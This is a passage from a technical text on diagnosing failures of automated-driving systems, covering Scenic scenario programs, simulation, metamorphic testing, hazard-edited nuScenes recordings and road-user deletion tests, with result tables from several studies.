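Intermediate outputs narrow the choice further. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) replayed data from track tests in a tool that displays Apollo's perception, prediction and planning. The replay showed that in some runs Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which is a perception fault. More often, it alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking, which is a planning fault. An observer at the roadside would have seen unsafe driving in both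 cases and could not have told the two faults apart.

The diagnosis remains somewhat uncertain because the tester can speak only for the changes tried, but it is often good enough for choosing a repair. If engineers add labelled pictures of people with carts to the training data and the vehicle then stops for carts it has not encountered before, that result supports the diagnosis.

The reply is much weaker for an end-to-end planner, which may have no object list that the path depends on. In that case, the tester can't substitute a true list and can rely only on the paired changes. If the planner consistently fails with carts, the cause could be a wrong representation, a wrong rule or a lack of any response to carts, and varying the scene from outside may never show which.

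## Varying a failure in simulation

Testers can rarely repeat a failed drive on the road with only one feature changed. The light changes, the other drivers leave, and it would be unsafe to have a pedestrian step in front of the vehicle repeatedly. A simulator removes these obstacles once someone has described the failed drive in a form that a computer can vary.

### Scenarios as programs

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language of the same name that can be used to vary a failure in simulation. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and the behaviour of the road users in them. The software draws samples from the distribution, and a simulator turns each sample into an image or a drive. A program can be as short as two lines, one for the car carrying the camera and one for another car. Since neither line gives a position, the software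 puts each car at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic.

A longer program describes a badly parked car. It picks a random visible point on the kerb, places a car half a metre to the left of it, and turns the car 10 to 20 degrees away from the direction of the road. Scenic discards impossible scenes, such as those where two cars overlap, and programmers can add other conditions that scenes must meet. They can also give road users behaviours, such as following a lane and braking hard whenever an object comes within five metres.

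To diagnose a failure, the tester starts with a program that fixes every value, then replaces one value with a range. In the earlier example of a person pushing a loaded cart, the first program would fix the person's path and speed, the size of the cart and the amount of rain. A second program would let the rain vary from none to heavy and keep everything else fixed. Scenic also has a command that adds random noise to an object's position and heading, which helps to show whether a failure depends on the object's exact position.

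The simulator limits what a program can vary. Fremont and colleagues rendered many of their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where they could choose a car's model and colour but could not reshape the models.

### From a recording to a program

An experienced engineer may need several hours to write and debug such a program for a real crash, according to Miao, Fainekos and colleagues (2024) in *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations*. They used GPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have since surpassed, to translate dashcam videos of crashes into Scenic programs. They first showed it 20 hand-written programs with matching simulated videos. A second GPT-4o set-up then estimated the probability that each of ten features, such as rain or a car cutting in, was present in the real video and in the simulated one. If the two estimates differed too much, the first model revised the program.

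Of 50 randomly chosen crash videos, 32 went through the whole process without human help, in 1.5 minutes on average. The other 18 produced errors, such as keywords that Scenic doesn't support. Miao and colleagues call these results preliminary and had not yet formally measured the accuracy of the rebuilt scenes. They allowed larger differences in weather and road type than in the movements of other vehicles, to vary the tests while preserving the core driving behaviour. A tester who suspects that rain caused a failure would need the weather to match more closely than the vehicles' movements.

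A developer's own logs record what an automated vehicle perceived, which a dashcam video does not. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, rebuilds disengagements from real test drives. In a disengagement, the automated system stops driving and a human takes over. The reconstruction software starts from the object lists that the vehicle's perception system produced during the drive, then corrects inaccurate positions, selects the relevant objects, and revises false and missed detections.

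These corrections are needed to recover the real scene, but they can also remove the cause of the failure. If the vehicle braked for a "ghost" object, the corrected scenario omits that object, and the vehicle may drive through without trouble. The tester should therefore also keep the original object list and compare how the planner behaves with each, as in the earlier test with the true objects.

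Zhu also asked 16 developers and test engineers which conditions might cause trouble in ten scenarios taken from 192 minutes of driving video from Hamburg. They listed 122 conditions, including remnants of yellow lane markings, a truck with an open rear and bare trees in autumn. Only 15 of these came up in more than one scenario, so a failure in a different scenario needs its own list of suspected conditions.

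### Debugging one misclassified image

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to investigate a single error by SqueezeDet, a small neural network that detects objects in road images. They had trained it on 4,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V. The network was already several years old when their paper came out, and its scores don't show how well current perception systems perform, but the way they searched for the cause of the error is still useful.

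The image showed one car from behind at a slight angle, and the network reported three. Precision (the share of reported cars that are real) was therefore 33.3%, and recall (the share of real cars that the network reports) was 100%. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied a few features, and they generated 150 images from each.

| Features that varied | Precision | Recall |
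|---|---|---|
| None (the original image) | 33.3% | 100% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% | 100% |
| Background | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| Small changes in position and heading | 62.8% | 100% |
| Position, with the car staying close | 53.1% | 99.3% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% | 98.6% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% | 100% |
| Position, with the car staying close at the same apparent angle | 52.4% | 100% |
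| Car model, with the car staying close | 58.6% | 100% |

If precision rises a lot when a feature varies, the original value of that feature probably contributed to the error. In the first three tests, car model and colour had the largest effect and background the smallest. Later comparisons suggested that viewing angle and distance also mattered. Precision rose from 58.9% to 67.5% when the angle could vary along with the position, and fell from 58.9% to 52.4% when the car stayed close. Among close cars, varying the model raised precision less, from 53.1% to 58.6%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that car model, closeness to the camera and viewing angle all contributed, and chose closeness as the main target for the repair.

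Replacing 400 of the training images with new images of close cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell slightly, from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using images of close cars seen at a shallow angle instead raised precision only to 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image reduced it to 78.7%, presumably because the network adapted too closely to one picture. The improvement from close cars is good evidence that closeness mattered, because the general test set did not consist of variants of the failed image. It doesn't establish that closeness mattered more than car model, since no retraining run targeted car models.

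The table also suggests that the background may have mattered after all. Precision was 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied against the original background, but 61.3% when the background varied too. The effect of the car's appearance seems to depend on what is behind it. In *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) argue that scenario tests tend to vary an object's size, colour or shape and neglect its relation to its surroundings. A system might, for instance, recognise people in front of buildings but miss them in front of a park. A tester can catch such cases by varying features in pairs after varying them one at a time.

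The test of small changes in position and heading is also hard to interpret because the noise altered the car's colour too, so any of the three changes could have caused the rise to 62.8%.

Every variant contained one car, and the network found it in nearly every image, so the error was detecting extra cars. The network seems to be fragile when the car is close, although tests at a series of graded distances would be better evidence. The test also doesn't show whether the error would affect driving. A planner that brakes for one car ahead would probably brake in much the same way for three overlapping ones.

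### Rules that describe many failures

A tester with thousands of test images can use software to search for what the failures have in common. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* for a version of SqueezeDet they had trained on 10,000 images from the same game. These results are also dated.

They generated 950 images from a Scenic program and recorded the weather, the time, and each car's position, model and colour. They counted an image as correct if the detector's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was above 0.8. They then used two standard methods to find short rules that separated correct images from incorrect ones. One builds a decision tree, which splits the images by one feature after another. The other, called anchors, looks for conditions that almost guarantee a given result. Finally,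 they added the best failure rule to the program as a restriction and generated 500 new images to test whether the detector failed more often.

| Scenario | Failures before | Failures with the rule | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car protruding from a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Car within 8.84 m; one particular model |
| One car partly hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | Nearer car within 11.3 m; after 7:30; any weather except the game's "neutral" setting |
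| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Before 8:00; "neutral" weather; one car's heading and another's colour |
| One car cutting in, with an oncoming car over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three particular models; narrow ranges of colour |

Rules for success also worked. In the traffic-island scenario, the detector was correct in 65.3% of all images and in 89.4% of those that satisfied the rule, which amounted to a distance of more than about 11 metres. This agrees with what Fremont and colleagues found for close cars.

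Random sampling gives these rules an advantage over patterns in road recordings. On real roads, raincoats and rain occur together, but a program can draw clothing and weather independently, so a rule based only on raincoats is unlikely to reflect an effect of rain. The advantage disappears where the program makes features depend on each other. In the traffic-island scenario, the camera never moved, so the other car's map coordinate and its distance from the camera carried almost the same information.

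A rule describes failures but doesn't explain them. The rule for the last scenario in the table combines three car models with three ranges of colour, and it's hard to imagine a single cause behind all six conditions. The tester can drop one condition at a time from the program and check whether the failure rate falls. Kim and colleagues also found that their failure rules had very low recall, in some cases zero, on a separate set of test images. The rules described small groups of failures well but missed most of the others, so collecting training data to match one rule would probably leave many failures unrepaired.

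### A failure without perception

Fremont and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their agent had a planner and a controller that could follow lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid collisions. It had no perception component, so any fault in the agent had to lie in planning or control. This is equivalent to giving the planner the true object list in every test.

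The agent had to turn right at an intersection. As it approached, its light turned green, but a crossing car ran the red light. Fremont and colleagues varied the crossing car's speed, the distance between the two cars when the light changed, and the intersection. They required the agent to always stay more than five metres from the crossing car. The agent broke this requirement in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% of 2,000 runs on another.

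The distance at which the light changed had the most influence. Fremont and colleagues give the tested range as 10 to 20 metres but also report that most failures occurred at 15 to 25 metres, so the critical distance is uncertain. Among intersections, the agent failed most often at those with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres. In further tests at such intersections, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same moment. For a safe result, one car would have had to finish its manoeuvre before the other.

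This account of the failure is plausible, but the intersections came from existing maps and may have differed in more than lanes and radius. Two artificial intersections that differed only in radius would give a cleaner test. Cars can also break the five-metre requirement without danger when they are side by side in neighbouring lanes, so a tester could count separately the runs in which both cars entered the same lane.

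Varying the timing in smaller steps would help to distinguish the possible faults in the planner. If the agent merges into the crossing car's lane at almost any timing, it probably lacks a rule for yielding to a car that is about to enter the same lane, which would be a misunderstanding. If it yields at most timings but fails within a narrow range, fragility is more likely.

### Tests without a known correct answer

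Someone had to choose the limit used in the right-turn test. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two outputs instead of checking one output against a correct answer. The tester runs a scenario x and a changed version T(x), then compares the results f(x) and f(T(x)). If the change should make no difference, the relation is |f(x) − f(T(x))| ≤ ε, where ε is the permitted deviation. If the change should make the vehicle slow down, the relation is f(T(x)) < f(x), where f is the vehicle's speed.

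Suppose a model steers 12 degrees to the left on a dry bend and 3 degrees to the left on the same bend in snow, and the tester permits a deviation of 1 degree. The relation fails, so the tester knows that at least one of the angles is wrong, but not which one. To diagnose the failure, the tester still has to find out where each angle would take the vehicle.

Liang and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to six learned driving models. Four, including NVIDIA's PilotNet, used one camera image at a time, and two used several. The researchers defined the violation rate as the share of changed test cases in which a model breaks the expected relation. They also checked whether each changed image contained the requested change and whether the road type had stayed the same. Without these checks, if an edit added snow but accidentally removed a side road, the model's response could be wrongly counted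 as a fault.

A broken relation isn't always dangerous. Liang and colleagues therefore recruited 15 licensed drivers to compare the violations with what people regard as unsafe, and had three specialists in metamorphic testing assess the relations. If a model broke a relation in 30% of cases and drivers considered half of those harmless, only 15% of all cases would indicate a safety problem.

Two studies from 2025 extend the relations to weather, road features and other road users. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* applies 11 relations in a simulator. Some require the vehicle to slow down when the weather changes from sun to rain or another vehicle appears ahead. Others require a vehicle avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when the obstacle's speed changes or more road users appear. *A Digital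 Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* includes a relation that narrows the lane while keeping its direction and angle.

The steering relations hold only under certain conditions, which the tester has to state. If the new road user stands exactly where the vehicle was going to swerve, unchanged steering is the wrong response. If an obstacle speeds up, it may clear the lane and make the swerve unnecessary. In both cases, the change becomes response-altering, and a vehicle that violates the relation could be driving well.

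### Changing sensors and other drivers

CARLA lets testers simulate bad weather and a blocked lens separately, which helps separate the effects of rain described earlier. In *S-RAF*, Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024) tested three driving agents from the CARLA competitions of 2020 to 2022. They covered parts of the camera image, removed some of the lidar's beams, added noise to the position data, worsened the weather and let pedestrians cross away from crosswalks.

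The experiments used a common driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. An agent that stops after 60% of the route without any offence gets the same score as one that completes the route with a penalty factor of 0.6. The first may have lost its camera image and stopped safely, while the second may have hit someone. A tester looking for causes therefore needs the log and both parts of the score.

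Other drivers are harder to vary than lenses because they react. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded scene that ended safely and changes the behaviour of one road user. It first estimates whose behaviour is doing most to prevent a collision, by giving each road user a score. If a road user and the tested vehicle are heading for the same crossing point, it adds half a second to the gap between their arrival times and divides their relative speed by the total. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, a car that would arrive two seconds after the tested vehicle scores 4, and one that would arrive half a second after it scores 10. For two vehicles in the same lane, the score is their closing speed divided by the smallest distance between them.

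The software then plans a new path for the road user with the highest score. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible path in many small steps. During these steps, the software pulls the path towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival times. The other road users respond as the model has learned from recorded traffic. In one example, a car on a side road originally waits for the tested vehicle to pass, but in the changed version it pulls out and the tested vehicle has to brake hard.

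In tests of CounterScene on 100 recorded scenes, the chosen road user and the tested vehicle collided in 22.7% of cases over periods of 8 to 10 seconds. The rate was 12.3% for CCDiff, which Jing and colleagues treat as the strongest competing method, and 15.3% for STRIVE, an older method. CounterScene's paths also stayed closer to the recordings than those of either method.

These percentages measure how well the software creates dangerous scenes, not how often a driving system fails. Jing and colleagues generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous one, and they did the same for the competing methods. If each version had an independent 1.6% chance of a collision, about 23% of scenes would have a collision in at least one of their 16 versions. A tester who wants to know how often a vehicle fails should keep all 16 versions.

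In a separate comparison, using the scores to choose the road user had little effect on the collision rate, which was 11.0% with the scores and 10.0% with a random choice. The scores had more effect on realism, keeping the paths about 30% closer to the recordings than a random choice did. This matters for diagnosis because a road user who has to behave strangely to cause a collision adds a second unusual feature to the scene.

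The recorded scene and its changed version form a useful pair. The tested vehicle should drive on when the other car waits and brake when that car pulls out. But the two scenes may differ in other ways, because a third driver may also react to the car that pulls out. The tester should compare the paths of all the vehicles in both scenes before attributing a failure to the first change.

### Faults of the simulator

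The simulator itself causes some failures. Kim and colleagues found that Grand Theft Auto V sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera even though their program contained none, and the detector often mistook these pedestrians for cars. The game didn't record them as scene features, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why one of their methods did poorly in the junction scenario. A tester can catch these cases by looking at a sample of the images the detector got wrong.

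Simulators also lack some objects. CARLA had no animal model when Miao and colleagues rebuilt a crash in which an animal ran into the road, so they used a pedestrian instead. The vehicle still needs to make an emergency manoeuvre, but the test can't show whether it would recognise an animal and stop for it.

A third kind of false failure is a collision that no driver could have avoided. A vehicle at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 14 metres to brake, as calculated earlier, and travels another 7 metres if it takes half a second to react. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the collision is not evidence of a fault in the planner. Testers especially need to check for this when they have used software to search for collisions, because the search can favour unavoidable ones.

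Running the same program in a second simulator is an easy test for some of these faults. Fremont and colleagues designed part of Scenic so that a program can run unchanged in both CARLA and LGSVL, another driving simulator. If the vehicle fails in only one of them, the tester should look for a difference in how the simulators draw the scene or move the vehicle. Failure in both is less informative, because two simulators can share a simplification, such as wet roads that reflect too little light.

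Only real data can show whether the failure carries over to the road. Fremont and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained entirely on images from Grand Theft Auto V performed well on real ones. But that result is about average performance, and a particular error may still depend on how the game draws a tail light. Fremont and colleagues also used Scenic to test Apollo in a simulator and on a track. In the track tests, as described earlier, Apollo missed pedestrians. The CARLA agent could not have shown this kind of failure because it had no perception.

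Track time is expensive, so testers may have only a few real runs for each simulated failure. If a vehicle fails in 30% of simulated runs and the track reproduces the scenario perfectly, five track runs will still all succeed about one time in six, so five successes are weak evidence that the simulation is wrong. A failure that occurs on the track but never in simulation is more informative, because it suggests that the simulated scene lacks a condition the failure depends on. Rebuilding disengagements, as Zhu does, allows the same check with failures that have already happened.

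Existing recordings offer many more real examples than a test track. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to search them. Experts first draw a diagram of suspected reasons why a lidar system misses objects, such as occlusion and reflection. Software estimates the strength of each link in the diagram from one set of recordings, then searches a second set for scenes whose results would be unusual if the diagram were right. Experts inspect those scenes for a missing cause, such as heavy traffic, and add it to the diagram. If fewer scenes then look unusual, that is some evidence for the new cause.

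The same method can test a suspicion from a simulator, such as that close cars confuse the detector. It can't fully separate features that nearly always occur together. Adee and colleagues also allow for one cause that acts in two ways, such as heavy traffic that hides some objects and makes others harder to detect. It's easier to isolate a feature in the simulator, but the recordings are better evidence of whether the effect exists with real sensors. If the two disagree and the tester suspects the rendering, they can insert the hazard into real camera images. This keeps most of the picture real, but a recorded scene can't react to what the vehicle does.

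## Editing recordings of real scenes

An edited recording keeps the light, road surface and clutter of a real drive, so only the edited part depends on how well software can draw it. The tester runs the planner twice on the same moment of the drive, first with the original camera images and then with images that differ in one feature. The vehicle's speed, its past movement, the route instruction and the planner's settings stay the same. Any difference between the two planned paths comes from the edit, provided the planner always gives the same output for the same input. If it doesn't, the tester has to repeat the original run to measure how much the path varies without any edit.

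A diagnosis needs both edits that should change the vehicle's response, such as putting a person with a cart in its lane, and edits that should not, such as erasing a car parked on a side street. The second kind is needed because a planner that brakes whenever an image looks odd would pass every test with an inserted hazard.

### Hazards inserted into nuScenes

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserts hazards into nuScenes, a public dataset of drives recorded by several cameras around the vehicle. It defines 21 tasks in six families: sudden emergence (25.6% of the final pairs), bypass and gap conflicts (25.0%), lane blockage (19.8%), road-surface hazards (17.0%), intersection conflicts (9.1%), and signal and rule conflicts (3.6%). The families depend more on the response a hazard calls for than on its appearance. For the same vehicle, the planner may need to stop if it blocks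 the lane, yield if it occupies an intersection, or go round it if there is room.

The 850 scenes and 21 tasks gave 17,850 possible combinations. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, selected 3,446 of them as suitable based on the road layout, free space and places where a hazard could be hidden. It also chose a position for each hazard and wrote instructions for an image editor, which had to change only that spot in each camera view. A reviewing model then checked that the hazard was correct, visible and physically plausible, that the camera views were consistent with each other, and that the rest of the scene was intact. It approved 3,181 pairs.

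People inspected 168 of the approved pairs and accepted 163, or 97%. The 95% Wilson interval is 93–99%, so roughly 40 to 215 of the 3,181 pairs may be faulty. That is too few to explain failures in most scenes. But a person can judge only whether an edit looks right, and a planner may respond to traces of the edit that people don't notice.

### Scoring a path without a reference

Once a hazard lies across the human driver's recorded path, that path is no longer a valid answer. Luo and colleagues instead mark a four-sided hazard region on the ground. It covers the object or damaged road surface or, for signals and intersections, the area the vehicle must not enter. They then sweep the vehicle's outline along the planned path and compare the swept area with the region. They use four measures:

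- **Unsafe Rate (UR)** is the share of edited scenes in which the swept area overlaps the hazard region.
- **Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC)** is (1/N) Σ (1 − uᵢ) · min(dᵢ/d_safe, 1). Here uᵢ is 1 if the path enters the region in scene i and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the smallest distance between the swept area and the region, and d_safe is the required clearance.
- **Hazard Proximity Response (HPR)** is (1/N) Σ (1 − uᵢ) · d_safe/(|dᵢ − d_safe| + d_safe). It is highest when the clearance is exactly the required one.
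- **Counterfactual Trajectory Shift (CTS)** is the average distance between the positions planned for the same moment with the original and the edited images.

Suppose the required clearance is one metre. A path that passes half a metre from the hazard scores 0.5 for HCC and 0.67 for HPR. A path that passes three metres away scores 1 for HCC and 0.33 for HPR. A path that barely misses the region still scores about 0.5 for HPR, so Luo and colleagues base their safety comparisons on UR and HCC.

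### Results for seven planners

Four of the seven planners use a vision-language model: Impromptu VLA, OmniDrive, AutoVLA and LightEMMA. The last column below is HCC divided by the share of scenes in which the planner's path stayed out of the hazard region. It shows how much of the required clearance the planner left, on average, in those scenes.

| Planner | UR | HCC | HPR | CTS | Share of required clearance when it missed the hazard |
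|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 18.6% | 1.57 m | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 2.20 m | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 1.68 m | 91% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 1.68 m | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 1.97 m | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 1.40 m | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 1.25 m | 62% |

Each planner's path entered the hazard region in more than three quarters of the edited scenes. Luo and colleagues describe three failure patterns. In the first, the planner ignores the hazard and keeps roughly its original path. In the second, the path changes noticeably but in the wrong direction or by too little, and still enters the region. In the third, the path avoids the region but passes too close to it. The third pattern was probably most common with AutoVLA and OmniDrive, which left little more than half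 the required clearance when they avoided the region.

A changed path doesn't prove that a planner has understood the hazard. Impromptu VLA's path moved the most, by 2.20 metres on average, but it entered the region slightly more often than ST-P3's, which moved by 1.57 metres. For all seven planners, the path changed more along the road than across it, so the edits mainly affected planned speed. CTS is the same whether a planner shortens or lengthens its path by two metres, so it can't show on its own whether the vehicle would have braked or accelerated.

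Making an edit in both directions helps show what a planner is responding to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) includes 193 images in which a green traffic light is changed to red and 95 in which a red one is changed to green. In its examples of successful edits, a new red light, stop sign or pedestrian shortens the planned path or adds braking. A planner that slows for a new red light and speeds up for a new green one is responding to the colour, but one that slows for both may be responding to the edit itself.

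The results also varied little between families. Impromptu VLA's HCC ranged from 17.9% to 20.3%, and AutoVLA's from 9.6% to 12.9%. A planner that understood pedestrians but not damaged roads should do much better on sudden emergence than on road-surface hazards. The similar scores suggest a more general cause, for example that the planners rely heavily on the vehicle's current speed and rarely change the plan when a new object appears.

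ST-P3's first place needs cautious interpretation, because the planner dates from 2022 and is the oldest in the comparison. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports an average path error of 3.28 metres for ST-P3 on unedited nuScenes recordings, against 0.94 metres for UniAD, another end-to-end planner. A path that is often three metres from the human driver's may miss a hazard in the middle of the lane by accident.

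### Edits that should make no difference

In their main text, Luo and colleagues don't report a control with harmless edits or how often the original paths cross the places where hazards later appear. The second would be easier to report, since they needed the original paths to calculate CTS.

An Unsafe Rate can hide very different behaviour unless it is reported with the rate at which the original paths cross the same region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner's original paths cross the later hazard region in 850 of 1,000 scenes and its edited paths in 790. The Unsafe Rate is 79%, but the edit lowered the crossing rate by only six percentage points. In 150 scenes, the original path already missed the region, perhaps because the vehicle was moving slowly and its three-second plan ended before reaching the hazard. The six-point drop is also a net figure. If the edit moved 100 paths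 out of the region and 40 into it, the planner reacted in 140 scenes and got worse in 40 of them.

A harmless edit tests whether the path changed because of the hazard or because the image had been altered. If the hazard is a person with a cart in the lane, the tester could insert the same person and cart on the pavement, facing away from the road. If the hazard edit moves the path by 1.6 metres and the harmless edit moves it by 1.5, the cart's position in the lane has hardly any effect. If the harmless edit moves it by only 0.2 metres, the response is specific to the hazard, though it may still be too small.

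Some recent studies include such controls. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) generates one set of nuScenes scenes that follows the original layout and movements exactly, and other sets that change the surrounding vehicles. The unchanged set shows how much the generated video alone lowers a planner's scores. The planner did noticeably worse on the changed sets than on the unchanged one, so the altered traffic made the task harder.

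In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared relevant and irrelevant edits directly. They took 400 daytime frames with a vehicle ahead and 400 with an open road. The relevant edits removed the vehicle ahead or inserted a pedestrian, and the irrelevant ones changed the scene to night or rain. Each of the four edits had 400 pairs of original and edited images. The encoder, the first part of a model, converts an image into a list of numbers. They measured how far each edit moved this output as ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖/‖z(x)‖, where z(x) is the output for the original image and z(x′) is the output for the edited one.

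| Encoder | Shift from relevant edits | Shift from night and rain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SparseWAM*'s own | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 VAE | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |

Three of the four encoders responded more to the weather and light than to a pedestrian or a missing vehicle. This is limited cause for concern, because night changes every pixel and a pedestrian changes few, and these three are general-purpose image and video encoders. The fourth was trained for driving by the people who devised the comparison. A planner can also discard most of what an encoder passes on. The ratio of the two responses is therefore not firm evidence about driving until someone measures how the same edits change the planned path, as the check-up in *Beyond the Leaderboard* does.

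### Deleting road users who should not matter

The benchmark *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deletes road users from recorded scenes instead of inserting hazards. The researchers tested models from Google and Waymo that forecast movement from a map and the recorded tracks of road users. The models had to forecast the path of the recording vehicle, which makes the task close to planning. The researchers deleted a road user by marking its track as invalid at every moment, so there were no image edits to leave visible traces.

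For each 20-second recording, five people marked every road user who influenced the vehicle's driving. A road user counted as causal if any of the five had marked it. This rule was cautious because deleting a road user who mattered would make the recorded path wrong. On average, only 13% of road users were causal, and these were 28 metres from the vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Of the causal road users, 24% were marked by only one labeller, so people often disagreed about who mattered.

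Each model produced six possible paths. The error, minADE, is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Roelofs and colleagues deleted all non-causal road users and calculated how much the error changed in each scene, ignoring whether it rose or fell.

| Model | Error before | Error after | Average change per scene | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
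| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |

Model versions trained to forecast every road user, not only the recording vehicle, fell within the same range of 25% to 38%. The average error barely changed because improvements in some scenes offset much of the worsening in others. For MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes after the deletion. It would have stayed the same in every scene if the deleted road users had no influence on the model, and fallen in about half if they acted like random noise. Most changes were small, but a few exceeded a metre and some reached eight metres. In one scene, the model stopped predicting the right turn that the driver made.

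Roelofs and colleagues also ran a comparison that *ExceptionDrive* lacks. They deleted as many non-causal road users from each scene as there were causal ones. This changed the error by 0.051 metres on average across the models, while deleting the causal ones changed it by 0.145 metres, so the models depended nearly three times as much on the road users that people considered important. Deleting all the non-causal ones changed the error by 0.131 metres, almost as much as deleting the causal ones, mainly because there were many more of them. The figure for causal road users is hard to interpret, though, because the recorded path may no longer be the right one once they are gone.

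Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models use other vehicles to work out where the road is, even though they have a map. In some scenes, forecasts did not follow the road layout once those vehicles were removed. This would be a shortcut, and adding new pictures of vehicles would not remove it. The researchers also suspect that the models had learned irrelevant patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, and that nearly empty scenes were rare in the training data. Training one model with random deletions of stationary road users reduced its average change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. This supports at least one of the last two explanations but doesn't distinguish between them.

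*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) disputes part of the finding because the labels leave out indirect influence. For example, an elderly pedestrian can cause the vehicle to slow by making another pedestrian step aside into its path. Labellers for *CausalAgents* had instructions not to trace such chains, for instance along a queue of five cars. Road users who don't matter individually can also matter together. If two pedestrians block the same lane, the way is clear only when both are deleted. In simulated crowds, Rahimi and colleagues found that the correct path often changed once they had removed more than two supposedly non-causal neighbours. Some of the "errors" in the 2022 results may therefore have been appropriate responses.

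They also built a simulated test in which they could remove one road user at a time and compute the correct new path. Forecasting models' errors in estimating the effect of non-causal road users were roughly a tenth as large as their errors for causal ones. The models tended to underestimate the causal effects, especially the indirect ones. Part of the gap is expected, because there is less room for error when the true effect is nearly zero. The result still suggests that testers should worry at least as much about models that respond too little to relevant road users as about models distracted by irrelevant ones. The intrusion rates in *ExceptionDrive* support the same conclusion, although its planners work from images and the forecasting models work from tracks.

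Researchers continue to use the deletion test. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) uses it to score a newer forecasting model, and *Beyond Simulation* (2025) applies the same idea to learned traffic simulators by separately checking how the simulators move the road users who influence the vehicle. The percentages from 2022 are out of date because they describe models several generations old, but the procedure works unchanged on new ones.

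### Weather and noise

Inserting a hazard usually changes a small part of the image, whereas fog changes all of it. This is the difference between the semantic and covariate shifts described earlier. Fang and colleagues added noise, fog, snow and brightness changes to nuScenes images at severity 5, the strongest setting. The table gives the average path error, then the share of planned paths that collide with a recorded road user. It omits SparseDrive, a sixth planner, because its scores for clean images are on a different basis.

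| Planner | Clean | Noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m; 1.61% | 5.29 m; 5.13% | 5.77 m; 5.38% | 7.69 m; 6.58% | 4.06 m; 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m; 0.29% | 1.38 m; 0.95% | 1.03 m; 0.32% | 1.18 m; 0.97% | 0.98 m; 0.33% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m; 0.07% | 0.80 m; 0.31% | 0.63 m; 0.12% | 0.97 m; 0.44% | 0.60 m; 0.12% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m; 0.08% | 0.77 m; 0.29% | 0.62 m; 0.12% | 1.03 m; 0.40% | 0.75 m; 0.20% |
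| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m; 0.18% | 0.65 m; 0.25% | 0.64 m; 0.36% | 0.64 m; 0.53% | 0.66 m; 0.26% |

Snow roughly tripled UniAD's collision rate, while fog hardly affected it, so "bad weather" is too broad a label for a fault. In snow, CoIRL-AD's path error rose by only a centimetre but its collision rate nearly tripled, so a tester needs both scores. CoIRL-AD may plan mostly from the vehicle's own motion, which adding snow to the images doesn't change, and no longer make the small corrections that keep it clear of other road users.

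Part of the loss looks like fragility. Fang and colleagues adapted the planners during the drive without labels, changing about 0.01% of their parameters on average. This recovered 30% of the loss in collision rate under noise. If such a small adjustment restores a response, the planner probably had that response already and the degraded image disrupted it. The rest of the loss could come from fragility or misunderstanding.

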